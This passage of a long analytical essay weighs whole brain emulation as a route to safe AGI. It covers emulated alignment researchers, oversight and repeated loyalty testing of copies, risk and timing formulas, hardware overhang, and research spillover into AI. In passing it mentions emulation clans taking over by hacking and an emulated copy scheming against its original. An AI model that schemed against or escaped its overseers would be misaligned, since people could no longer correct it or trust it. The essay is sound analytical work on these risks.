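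Linssen and Koene also published a paper that year on how to judge whether an emulation is accurate enough. According to Carboncopies' summary, they warn that emulation might come in "tiers", with money determining how fast a person thinks, how able they are and even how well they feel. Koene's balance depends on people having similar levels of ability, which they would not have in a society divided this way.

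## The case for using emulated researchers to build safe AGI

Koene hopes that emulated people will permanently remain among the leading minds. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman instead see emulation as a passing stage, and ask whether the world would handle AGI better if emulation came first. In a talk on their joint work, Salamon said it probably would, partly because a project could test and supervise emulated researchers more closely than biological ones.

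### An unstable stage

If human researchers are clever enough to design AGI, emulated ones running faster can design it sooner. Emulations could also change quickly in other ways. A brain is hard to improve piece by piece, but people could try variations in its biology or education and copy any that worked onto all the available hardware. An emulation could save its state when it was most productive and restart from there whenever it got tired, and a government could do the same to keep a worker loyal. Copies of one person, acting as a clan, might even take over economically or by hacking.

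Salamon lists four stable states the world could end up in: extinction, totalitarian rule, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion and a controlled one. Today's world and a world with emulations are not on the list because both would turn into something else. The case for emulation therefore depends on whether passing through a world with emulations improves the odds of a good final state. Showing that emulations could lead to totalitarian rule doesn't settle this, because today's world could lead there too.

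### What a careful project would gain

An emulation would behave much like the person scanned, so a project could write rules and design oversight before the technology existed. Safety measures for de novo AI depend more on designs that nobody has made yet. One participant in an online discussion of emulation argued that developers of de novo AI can give up safety for speed and still have something that works, whereas an emulation that works at all will have roughly the motives of the person scanned. The participant acknowledged that builders in a hurry might still accept some damage to the emulated brain.

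Copying would also make testing more thorough. After one staged temptation, a biological candidate knows about such tests, but a project could start the same saved emulation a thousand times, varying the temptation, and it would never remember the earlier trials. Even a thousand trials would cover only the situations the testers had thought of. The project could then give the emulation a narrow job inside a closely watched organisation. Salamon illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison design in which an unseen guard can watch every inmate, and admitted that the arrangement was dystopian and that moral objections might rule it out.

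Some advantages would remain without that degree of control. Copies of one person should cooperate more easily than strangers. Digital people need not die, so they might care more about the distant future. They might also take warnings about the next technological upheaval more seriously after living through one. These are guesses about psychology, and the last could easily be wrong, since people who have come through one upheaval safely may expect to survive another.

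### Four years into four thousand

An arms race rewards teams that skip precautions. Salamon's remedy starts from the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. Suppose the leader in a race for AGI has a similar lead and reaches emulation first, with enough hardware to run its researchers a thousand times faster than a biological brain:

4 calendar years × 1,000 = 4,000 years of thinking time

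With a hundredfold speedup, the leader could spend 400 subjective years on safety and still finish ahead. With a fivefold speedup, roughly the most that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* allows, the leader would have 20 years.

Those years would also be more useful for reasoning than for experiments, because running the researchers faster wouldn't speed up the computers they experiment on. To an emulation thinking a thousand times faster than a person, a training run that takes a week would seem to last 19 years. A four-year lead would allow about 200 such runs in sequence. The researchers could prove theorems, read code and argue about designs for millennia, but if alignment depends on learning from one large experiment before planning the next, they would spend most of the 4,000 years waiting.

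Salamon counted it as an advantage that computers would seem slow to emulated researchers. Yudkowsky jokes that under "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. But emulations would speed up along with the computers they ran on, so computers would stop getting faster from their point of view. They could then keep better track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

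### Whether the race would restart

A reader of the 2011 workshop report objected in the online discussion that careless groups could have emulations too. The reader accepted that a group in sole control of emulation could spend thousands of subjective years on safe AI, whereas researchers without it have perhaps 50 to 80 years. But if other groups also had emulations, work on dangerous AI would speed up just as much.

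In the simple model used earlier for the timing argument, emulation improves the odds of a safe outcome if only the careful group has it, but not if everyone does. The model gives a safe superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving each year and a dangerous one 6%, so the safe one has one chance in seven of coming first. If emulation makes everybody's research a thousand times faster, the first superintelligence arrives in about a week, but the odds stay the same because both rates rise equally. If only the careful group has emulations, even a tenfold speedup raises its rate to 10% a year against 6%, which gives the safe one five chances in eight while the lead lasts. A thousandfold speedup gives it more than 99%. The model assumes that progress rises in step with speed and that the careful group never mistakes a dangerous design for a safe one.

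Another reader replied that a race for emulation would at least be fairer than a race for AGI. Safe AI is much harder to build than dangerous AI, so a careful group needs a large advantage to win a direct race. In a race for emulation, all sides are trying to build the same thing. For example, if safe AI takes six times as much work as dangerous AI and the careful group has a fifth of the world's resources, its chance of winning is about 4% in a direct race to AGI and 20% in a race to emulation.

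The objector agreed that the second race offered better odds but still thought them low. Careful groups are unlikely to have more resources than everyone else, and dangerous AI may arrive before the race for emulation begins.

The defender also argued that any group in sole control of emulation, careful or not, would have little reason to hurry toward AGI, because it would already have an enormous workforce and the power that goes with it. After thinking the matter over, it might well decide that safe AI was the best way forward. The objector answered that people can act stupidly without a strong reason. On this view, the practical lesson is to develop enough theory beforehand to make a deliberate delay respectable. A rival close behind would give the winner a reason to rush, though for emulations running a thousand times faster than humans, even a two-month lead would provide about 170 years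 of thought.

Sole control also brings back one of the outcomes on Salamon's list, because a group strong enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would be strong enough to rule them. Some supporters accept this. One, in the online discussion of emulation, imagined a single worldwide authority that used emulations to hold AI development to a safe pace, then took billions of subjective years to design a good AI. The outcome would then depend on the character of the people in charge and on whether that character changed.

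### Dalrymple's plan to run researchers faster

The idea returned in 2023, when David Dalrymple, a researcher then at Oxford and known online as davidad, gave a talk on a plan that he thought might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), Dalrymple discussed the plan in writing on the forum LessWrong with Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the forum member who organised the discussion. The organiser presented running alignment researchers faster as a third option, alongside slowing AI down and making the researchers more productive. OpenAI was then planning to build an automated alignment researcher, and the organiser thought that one copied from a person might be easier to trust than one based on a language model.

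Dalrymple's plan relies on the argument that people react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse much farther than across a synapse. Quick thinking must therefore depend on the synapses and on electrical activity at the cell membranes, so a scan could ignore most of the cell's other chemistry. The scan would still have to record many kinds of membrane protein, which control how each neuron responds. Dalrymple was about 70% confident that these proteins would be an obstacle.

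To see them, technicians would swell the brain tissue to 11 times its size in each direction, giving about 1.9 cubic metres to image. Dalrymple's cost estimate follows from the speed of one microscope, about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second:

1.9 ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of imaging

Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. X-rays from particle accelerators could do the imaging with about $3 billion of equipment, but they can hardly tell the proteins apart. X-ray imaging works only if the shapes of cells and synapses reveal which proteins are present, and Dalrymple thought that researchers would need the slower microscopes to find out.

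Sandberg worried more about the research process. Scientists would have to compare simulations with living tissue repeatedly, and when the two disagreed, they might keep adjusting the model's parameters without noticing that the model left something out. Dalrymple proposed practising on organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and check whether the model reproduced the recording. But an organoid has no behaviour, so the test could not show whether a copy had kept a memory or a skill.

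The most damaging criticism of using emulations for research was that they might not learn. Dalrymple wrote in the comments that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One commenter imagined such a copy of the physicist Edward Witten. It would know far more string theory than GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, but it could not write the papers that make Witten valuable, because it could not build new knowledge on top of new knowledge. Another commenter thought that a mathematics prodigy copied just before an exam might still pass it, though alignment research takes years rather than the few hours of an exam.

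Dalrymple thought "factored cognition" might get around this by splitting a hard problem among many workers, who each solve a small piece without having to remember the whole. He was very unsure whether this would work. He also thought that even an emulation that could learn would not save the world, which was part of the reason he was no longer pursuing the idea.

### Whether more time would be enough

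All these versions assume that able people can solve alignment if they have enough time. One commenter on Dalrymple's plan thought that ordinary alignment researchers could probably do it in a hundred years. Another guessed that the same researchers would choose a solution that sounded plausible but didn't work, and would kill everyone at the end of the hundred years.

Yudkowsky holds a similar view. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him as saying he no longer believes that today's civilisation would achieve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought people would first need to become more intelligent. If he is right, running emulated researchers faster would not be enough. The project would also have to make them more intelligent, and Salamon warned that altering them could quickly make them inhuman.

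The pessimists could be wrong about the hundred years, because the outcome depends on who the researchers are and whether anyone forces them to build something at the end. Researchers who could recognise their own ignorance would ask for another hundred years. With emulation, a project could copy its most cautious members, and a long lead would remove the deadline. But a thousand copies of a few people may share the same blind spots. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly argues that a small, isolated group working on AGI in secret probably could not solve alignment by itself.

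The choice of people may be narrow because scanning would destroy the brain. One commenter expected volunteers to be deeply atypical and potentially dangerous fanatics. Others pointed to astronauts, mountaineers who accept a high risk of death, and people who are already dying. Even so, the project would need volunteers who were also very good at alignment research.

### Low-fidelity emulation

Dalrymple presented his plan at a Foresight Institute workshop of about thirty researchers near Oxford in May 2023. According to the workshop's report, emulation can help with AI safety only if AGI is not imminent, a concerted effort can greatly speed up emulation, and that effort does not create other risks. One participant, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed the possibility of uploading a human within five years.

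Some workshop participants hoped to save time by leaving out most of the biology. In low-fidelity or "lo-fi" emulation, engineers record an animal's behaviour and brain activity and train a neural network to reproduce them. One group proposed filming a mouse throughout its life, training a network on the video and sound, then testing whether the model and the living mouse reacted alike to new tasks. They expected the project to cost about $10 million.

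The approach had become one of the main options by the next workshop, held in Berkeley in 2024. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, gives the participants' rough estimates:

| Target | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lo-fi mouse | $20 million | 4 years |
| Lo-fi macaque | $100 million | 5–6 years |
| Lo-fi human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| High-fidelity human | $2–4 billion | 10 years |

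The workshop's estimates were rough. Its group on lo-fi methods allowed up to 20 years for a comprehensive model of a human, nearly three times the figure in the table.

There is also much less reason to trust a lo-fi emulation. According to the platform argument, we can know what an emulated person is like because the copy has the same internal workings as the original. A network trained on brain recordings only has to match those recordings, and it may behave differently from the person in situations the recordings don't cover, as other AI systems do outside their training data. Thiergart raised this worry in 2023 about training a language-model-style network on brain activity. Dalrymple agreed that it was a serious possibility, though he thought brain activity was a slightly better guide than text.

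According to Rao, one risk of the lo-fi approach is that the resulting minds could behave unreliably in new situations, and one benefit is that engineers could easily modify them. For Salamon and Shulman's purpose, easy modification is also a danger, because anyone who obtained the model could change its motives. The high-fidelity group at the 2024 workshop considered its own approach safer.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) goes further and proposes training an AI system to imitate a person, without a scan. A faithful, faster copy of a person would show that a more intelligent agent can be almost perfectly aligned with a less intelligent one, and the system would have to imitate the person closely enough to be aligned in the same way. The main concern the post raises is that the system might also learn to predict the world around the person. Preventing this would require a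 very carefully constructed training environment. The post also grants that even a true emulation might scheme against its original if the original forced it to work constantly. Salamon's project would have to avoid giving its researchers the same motive.

### Digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, brought a related idea to a wider audience in *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* (2021). He used "digital people" to mean detailed computer simulations of specific people. He wrote mainly about their effects on productivity, social science and the settlement of space, and warned that without protection for their rights they could live in a dystopia.

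Others argued that digital people could reduce the risk from AI, because they could check the work of AI systems more cheaply than biological people can, and because employers who could hire them would have less reason to build AGI. They added that a world used to digital criminals and spies would police its computers better. Critics replied that an economy full of digital people would grow faster and could therefore spend more on AI, even if a smaller share of it went to AI. One of Karnofsky's readers suspected that narrower AI would take over most of the jobs that digital people were supposed to excel at.

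In *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky puts powerful AI first, writing that advances in AI could quickly lead to digital people. This order is a problem for anyone who wants digital people to make the first AGI safe. Salamon had considered a version of this sequence, in which a partly controlled AGI helps build emulations, which then build a more advanced AGI. This could work only if people stopped improving the first AGI while they waited.

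The FAQ also argues that accurate simulations of people would be conscious and would feel pain and pleasure as people do. If so, a project that restarted an emulated researcher a thousand times to test their loyalty would be testing someone who could suffer. *Digital people*, a reply to Karnofsky, questions whether simulations on silicon would be conscious. Until someone settles that question, a project could not know how seriously its tests might wrong the researcher.

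### The proposals in 2026

Some groups still pursue the goal. In 2024 the Foresight Institute announced a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity emulation of a mouse brain, and it has been raising money for a larger grant programme. Leaders of Eon Systems attended Foresight's workshops, and the company's *Upload the Human* calls digital humans "aligned by definition" and the only credible path to aligned superintelligence. Salamon's argument doesn't go that far, because it allows for emulations that seize power or lose their values through competition.

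Eon is also far from copying a person. According to Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, the company has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and is adding about one more each month. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so scanning a whole one at that rate would take about 40 years, though the company says the rate is rising.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is the most detailed recent response to the plan to copy trusted researchers, and it is mostly negative. Besides raising doubts about timing, the author expects emulations to cost far more than either AI or biological researchers. The author sees a role for them mainly if governments agree on a global moratorium on further AI development that lasts until emulation is ready. The author guesses that there is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful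 in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that the world would manage a moratorium, or 1% for both.

In that scenario, the moratorium provides the time that Salamon expected to come from the leader's four-year head start. Suppose it lasts three years and the first useful emulation arrives after one. Emulated researchers working at five times human speed would then each get ten years of thinking done in the remaining two. Biological researchers would get only three years each, but there would be far more of them, and they could start on the first day.

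## How timing and the order of arrival change the risk

If emulated researchers build a safe AGI, the world will have gone through two upheavals, first the arrival of emulated people and then the arrival of AI. Bostrom argues in chapter 14 of his 2014 book that emulation would only postpone the problem of AI, because mature AI would be the more powerful technology and would make emulations obsolete except as a way of preserving particular people. Building emulations first therefore probably means going through two dangerous transitions, whereas building AI first may mean only one.

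### The break-even point

Let a be the chance of an existential catastrophe if people build AI directly. Let e be the chance of one during the transition to emulation, and b the chance of one when the surviving world later builds AI. The world faces the second danger only if it survives the first, which has probability 1 − e. Emulation first is safer only when

e + (1 − e) × b < a

or, put in terms of the later transition,

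b < (a − e) ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose the risk from building AI directly, a, is 40%. If the emulation stage carries a 10% risk, developing emulation first is safer only if the AI built afterwards carries a risk below 33%. If the emulation stage carries 30%, that limit falls to 14%. Even at 10%, an emulation stage that left AI as dangerous as before would raise the total risk to 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 46%. If the risk from the emulation stage, e, is as high as a, no later reduction in AI risk can bring the total below a.

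Participants in the 2011 workshop were more pessimistic. They gave de novo AI about a 14% chance of a good outcome, which implies about an 86% chance of catastrophe if every other outcome counts as one.

| Risk of building AI directly (a) | Risk of the emulation stage (e) | Later AI must be below (b) | Reduction in AI's danger this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% | 64% |
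| 86% | 10% | 84% | 2% |
| 86% | 30% | 80% | 7% |

For someone as pessimistic as those participants, even a very dangerous emulation stage is worth it if it makes AI slightly safer afterwards. For someone who puts the risk of AI at 40%, emulation would have to be much less dangerous or make AI much safer. Two people who agree about how emulations would behave could still disagree about which technology should come first, because they start from different values of a. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of the three numbers.

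### How dangerous the emulation stage would be

Bostrom considers three reasons to expect emulation to be safer than AI, and he doubts all of them.

People have long experience of human intelligence, so an emulation's abilities should be easier to predict than an AI's. Bostrom accepts this for an unmodified copy. But he argues that people could know a copied mind's present abilities without knowing how it will respond to changes meant to make it smarter, and that careful programmers might design an AI that is easier to understand as it develops. Since he wrote in 2014, people have gained years of experience with capable AI systems, which weakens emulation's advantage. AI's advantage has weakened too, because developers train these systems and understand their inner workings poorly, which is far from the transparent design that Bostrom had in mind.

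An emulation might also inherit human motives, but Bostrom argues that copying someone's values may take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to do a job. He adds that people can be cruel and selfish, especially when they have a chance at enormous power.

Emulation might lead to a slower takeoff. Emulations would probably use computers less efficiently than AI, so they would have less spare capacity to expand into. An AI might also absorb all the available hardware into one giant mind, while emulations would mostly become faster and more numerous. Bostrom thinks a slower takeoff is possible but far from clear. It would give people more time to react, but it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, in which several powers compete and none is in charge. Koene hopes for something like that, but Bostrom is very doubtful that it would be good.

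### Why AI might be less dangerous afterwards

The case for going through two transitions, first to emulation and then to AI, depends on emulation making the second one safer. Emulated people could be far more numerous than biological people and think much faster, so an AI would have less of an advantage over the people trying to control it. Bostrom gives this argument only modest weight, because the gap between the AI and the emulations could still be wide. He gives it more weight if the emulations are also smarter than most people, for example because the project copied its best researchers.

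Robin Hanson argues in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* that if nobody can prove in advance that an AI will be safe, people will have to control it while it runs. He thinks they will do that better if they are many and fast compared with the AI.

Bostrom also argues, as Salamon does, that fast emulations would lengthen the leader's head start. So b depends a good deal on how fast the first emulations run, as well as on who they are.

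### Who should favour a push

Even someone who thinks it is safer for emulation to arrive before AI might have no reason to speed it up. Bostrom points out that if emulation will arrive first anyway, speeding it up leaves less time to prepare and doesn't change the order.

Katja Grace, who studied the pace of technological change at AI Impacts, lists in *Superintelligence 27* the views that should make a person more willing to promote emulation. The first is pessimism about humans controlling AI, which means a high value of a in the formula. The second is relatively little worry about neuromorphic AI, multipolar outcomes and the second transition. The third is an expectation that emulation and AI will arrive at about the same time, since otherwise a push is unlikely to change which comes first. The last is a preference for superintelligence neither very early nor very late, since someone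 who wanted it as late as possible would avoid hastening any route to it, and someone who wanted it as early as possible could simply push AI.

Bostrom's condition about timing is the hardest to accept today. If *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is right that emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI, his conditions count against speeding up emulation, however safe emulations might be.

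### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new kind of mind could use at once. Sandberg and Shulman discussed it in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Their argument is about which ingredient of a thinking machine arrives last.

If computing power arrives last, the first human-level machine will need roughly all the hardware its makers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and the number of such machines can grow only as fast as computers improve. If an idea arrives last, computers will already be more powerful than the first machine needs, so its makers can run many copies, or one very fast one, almost immediately. For example, if the price of computing halves every two years and the idea comes ten years after the hardware was ready, the money that would have paid for one machine will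 pay for 32. After twenty years, it will pay for 1,024.

Sandberg thought progress in AI might well be limited by a lack of ideas, because computing power had grown about a billionfold since 1970 without a matching improvement in machine intelligence. More researchers would help only a little, since many discoveries have to happen in sequence. He therefore feared that AI would arrive late and very suddenly, and suggested preventing this by developing emulation early, with hardware as its only bottleneck. He thought it would be relatively good if insights from emulation research leaked into AI, since AI would then arrive while computing power was still scarce. The 2011 workshop treated the same leak as a danger.

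AI progress since 2010 has weakened part of this reasoning. Companies have made much of that progress by spending enormous sums on computing, so the best systems are already close to the limit of what their makers can afford to train. That leaves less reason to use emulation to avoid a sudden AI breakthrough. But running a trained system takes much less computing power than training it, so a company that trained an AGI could still run many copies on the same machines.

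Sandberg warned that emulations could have an overhang too. He explored this in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) by simulating 100,000 possible histories of the technology. In each one, emulation became possible only when computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. He then calculated how many emulations could be run for one million dollars at that point.

When computing was the last ingredient, a million dollars bought at most one emulation running at human speed, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. Society would have plenty of warning, because scientists would be emulating small animals while they waited for computers powerful enough to emulate a person. When neuroscience was last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after outsiders had concluded that the field was making no progress. The number of emulations per million dollars then varied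 widely. It was below 1,000 in half of all the scenarios but reached several billion in the top quarter.

Sandberg did not know how seriously to take the extreme cases, which arose when brains turned out simpler than expected. The model shows that much depends on which ingredient comes last, but it gives little guidance on which one that will be. Computing was last in 56% of the histories and neuroscience in 35%, but when Sandberg used different figures for past computer prices, the shares became 32% and 51%.

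### When sooner is safer

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger of emulation probably depends on the order in which the research succeeds. Broadly, they thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The first emulations would be few and slow, so employers, governments and courts would have time to adjust before there were billions of them.

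*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A company with a million such chips could therefore run between 25 and 100 emulated people. If emulation arrived tomorrow, hardware would severely limit the number of emulations. But the stock of chips is growing quickly because of AI, so the period in which emulation could arrive gradually may be shorter than it looked in 2014.

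Eckersley and Sandberg also made a weaker prediction that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Laboratories would then have scans of many people by the time they learned how to run them, so the initial population of emulations would be larger. A plausible benefit is that the emulations would be more varied. Sandberg's 2014 model suggests that if scanning came last, a few people's brains might become the templates for a great many copies, giving those people extraordinary influence.

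This is in tension with the argument about overhang. Scanning brains before understanding them makes it more likely that neuroscience will mature last, and in that case emulations could arrive suddenly and in huge numbers. Hanson thinks the transition would be most disruptive if models of brain cells matured last and least disruptive if computing did. He would speed up cell modelling most and scanning less, and would weakly favour slowing computing. Getting scanning first, neuroscience soon after, and cheap computing last could satisfy everyone, but nobody has proposed a way to arrange that order.

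Eckersley and Sandberg also thought the risk depended heavily on computer security. An emulated person needs only computing time to work, so a thief can use stolen computing time to run a workforce or an army. Thieves could also steal, copy or tamper with the emulated people themselves. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their machines, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal.

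Whether emulation research should be open also depends on whether computers can be made secure. They thought openness would make emulation safer if computers were secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity were deep and unavoidable. They leaned towards thinking computers could be secured, and tentatively recommended open science and open-source software. They made that judgement before AI systems could search for software flaws by themselves, so it deserves less confidence now.

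### Two different clocks

The tiebreaker at the 2011 workshop was that a push for emulation would bring superintelligence sooner, which seemed bad. Eckersley and Sandberg wrote that emulation would be safer if it came sooner. These claims are compatible because the workshop was concerned with how many years would be left for safety work before a dangerous machine exists, while Eckersley and Sandberg were concerned with how much computing power would be available when emulation arrives. Delay gives more time for safety work, but it also adds to the available computing power, which makes emulation riskier.

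Suppose computers will be able to run one affordable emulation in 20 years, but the neuroscience will take 35, and the price of computing halves every two years. When emulation arrives, the money that would have run one emulation in year 20 will run about 180. Finishing the neuroscience ten years earlier would cut that number to about 6, a much gentler start, but would also leave less time to prepare. If AI was due in 30 years, the first dangerous machine would now arrive in 25, five years sooner. If no AI was coming, it would arrive ten years sooner.

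Speeding up or slowing down an ingredient that isn't the bottleneck can affect the risk without changing when emulation arrives. If computing is the bottleneck, faster neuroscience gives more warning, because working emulations of animals appear earlier, but the research might also help someone build neuromorphic AI in the meantime. If neuroscience is the bottleneck, slower progress in computing shrinks the overhang.

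Computing is the one ingredient for which slower progress is better on both clocks, since slower chips would mean more time, less overhang or both. Bostrom also concluded that faster hardware was probably undesirable, but he saw little prospect of influencing it. Sandberg asked in 2010 who would want to slow down Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing, and the companies now buying chips for AI do not want to.

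Both clocks also leave out dangers unrelated to AI. Grace reports that Kenzi Amodei thought these dangers might be larger than Bostrom assumed. Astronomers see no sign of civilisations spreading among the stars, so some step between lifeless matter and a star-faring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step lies ahead of humanity, the obstacle is probably not a runaway AI, because a runaway AI would spread and be visible. On this view, waiting is riskier than it looks. One reader answered that an AI might destroy its makers and then not spread, which would also explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations.

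The objection somewhat supports emulation in particular. Hanson notes that emulated people would survive biological disasters especially well, though they would still depend on electricity, chips and whoever maintained them.

### Grace's doubt about a slow transition

Grace questioned whether the transition to emulation would be slow. In a comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Grace wrote that technology nearly always improves fairly smoothly, but that emulation is unusual because engineers would in effect be stealing a finished design. The situation would be like having an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology in a locked store nearby. People might get a little better at picking locks every year and gain nothing until they opened the lock and got all of it at once.

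Emulation could arrive abruptly because a badly flawed copy of a brain may be useless. Researchers might spend years producing models that had seizures or made no sense, then fix the last important error and have one that could do a physicist's work. AI has so far advanced more gradually, with each generation of systems somewhat more useful than the last.

Grace, Eckersley and Sandberg could all be right, because a machine's abilities can jump suddenly without the world changing suddenly. The first emulated physicist might appear overnight but cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour to run. The jump would become dangerous if it came late, when cheap hardware was already available. Grace's doubt therefore strengthens the case for any emulation arriving while computers are expensive. It also weakens the assumption that emulation would be gradual whenever it came.

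### Counting only people now alive

Most of these arguments assume what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which gives weight to everyone who might ever live. On this view, a delay of some decades matters little compared with a safer future. A person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, favours speed because many of them will die before a slow, careful programme delivers advanced technology that might have saved them.

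Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has worked this out for AI. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

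(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Safety research can make waiting worthwhile even on this view. When Bostrom assumes the risk falls over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work moves slowly, or if people care less about the distant future. He often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

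Applied to emulation, this raises the standard that a slower route has to meet. Suppose AI built directly would arrive in 10 years with a 40% risk of catastrophe, while the emulation route would deliver AI in 20. Bostrom's 40 years of remaining life correspond to a 2.5% risk of death each year, so the additional decade would kill about 22% of the people still alive at its start. To give someone now alive the same chance of reaching the good outcome, the emulation route must have a total risk of no more than 23%:

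(1 − 0.23) × 0.78 ≈ 0.60

With an emulation stage that carries a 10% risk, AI built afterwards would have to be below 14%, compared with 33% before.

Emulation might shorten that wait if it could itself preserve people. Hanson counts this as a reason to hurry, since emulated people who could afford to keep running would never have to die. But the likely scanning methods destroy the brain, so this reason appeals only to those who believe that a copy would be the same person. Anyone who thinks uploading kills the original has a reason to delay it.

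Bostrom left the impersonal view for later work, and in a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he declined to argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls Bostrom's conclusion "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Grace had also noticed a limit to the argument in 2015. People who care only about those now alive should fear catastrophe again once they have a fair chance of very long lives by other means. In Bostrom's formula, if ordinary medicine could give people 700 years without superintelligence, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 50%.

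## Whether emulation research would speed up other AI

The 2011 workshop's advice depended on how much emulation research would speed up other AI, which the participants could only guess. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's 2026 essay gives the fullest recent argument for expecting a large speedup. He would welcome a finished emulation, which he regards as a mostly aligned AGI that might be able to stop anyone from building a dangerous one, but he objects to what researchers would have to make first.

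### Why partial emulations come first

Benson-Tilsen defines a partial brain emulation as anything that puts into a computer some of what makes human brains powerful. He also uses the term for the tools and knowledge needed to make one. A partial emulation need not speak, think or learn. For example, a simulation of a single neuron that stayed accurate over long periods would count.

Emulating a whole person requires many such pieces, and some are much harder to get than others. A neuron's electrical signals last milliseconds, and neuroscientists have modelled them for decades. Changes in its gene activity unfold over hours and are far harder to follow. Some brain regions are easier to reach than others, and a mouse's brain is far smaller than a person's. Scientists will therefore get the easy pieces first, and a bigger budget would get them more pieces but probably not a complete emulation.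 To skip the partial stage, they would have to collect no brain data for 95% of the project and then collect all of it at once. Benson-Tilsen calls that possible but very unlikely.

He also expects emulation research to produce capable systems before trustworthy ones. A copy is trustworthy only if it keeps nearly everything that makes people decent, which he thinks depends on many features of the brain. A system can be useful with far fewer of those features. Partial results would be powerful without being humane, and AI companies are better equipped than anyone to use them. He thinks solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad.

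He sees the same pattern in the history of AI safety. Researchers could not learn how to make AGI safe without learning something about how AGI would work. Some published what they learned, which sped up AI without solving alignment, while others avoided the subject and learned too little to solve it.

Harm along the way does not by itself make the research harmful overall. Suppose that partial results raise the risk of catastrophe by H whether or not the project finishes, and that a finished emulation lowers it by G. The research helps only if

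(chance of finishing) × G > H

If G is 20 percentage points and H is 2, the project needs a better than one in ten chance of finishing. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation is so hard that a project is far more likely to stall partway than to finish. If H is only a tenth of a point, the threshold falls to one in 200, so the size of the spillover matters as much as whether there is any.

In an exchange that appears in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that the quality of a running emulation would jump at a sharp threshold as the technology improved, as Grace also expected. This seems to make partial emulations less worrying because it delays emulated workers, but it delays the use of parts of emulations in other AI only if those parts are useless outside a whole brain. An AI developer who wanted only a better way for machines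 to learn could take it from an emulation that never had a coherent thought.

### Filling gaps, sealing the project and copying blindly

Engineers might use machine learning to fill the hardest gaps in an emulation. Where they cannot measure how part of the brain behaves, they would train the model until its overall behaviour matched the data. Benson-Tilsen points to two 2024 models of the fruit fly brain that already set parameters this way, one by matching behaviour and one by training on a task.

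He answers that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and training finds one that works, which need not be the human one. The copy might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then drift into behaviour the person would never have shown, because its learning rules aren't human. Each gap that engineers fill this way makes the copy more capable but leaves less reason to trust it. It also shows AI developers how to train an incomplete brain model into a more capable system. The objection is strongest against low-fidelity emulation, which consists almost entirely of such training. It is weaker against a project that trains a few unknown values inside an accurate wiring map, because the map rules out many of the wrong mechanisms.

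A well-funded project might also avoid speeding up other AI by working in secret and releasing nothing until it had copied a person. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could keep that secret for the many years needed to build what would be the most complex structure people had ever made. Staff leave and take methods with them, and outsiders who learn only that something is possible will look for their own way to do it. Suppliers would know about the project too. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 specialised microscopes, far more than manufacturers now make.

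The remaining way to keep emulation research from speeding up other AI is to copy the brain without understanding it, which is roughly what Sandberg and Koene had in mind at the online workshop that Carboncopies held in 2019. In the purest version, researchers would scan every atom of a brain and run the result, and if it failed, they would disband and publish nothing. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is coherent but thinks no real project could stick to it, because researchers would need small test models and would look for simplifications to reduce the computation. Byrnes gives the example of *Pong*, a 1972 video game. Even the fastest modern computer cannot simulate every transistor in its hardware at normal speed, so a usable copy has to reproduce the game's logic. A method for copying a whole brain would also copy a small piece of cortex, which somebody else could duplicate many times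 and train.

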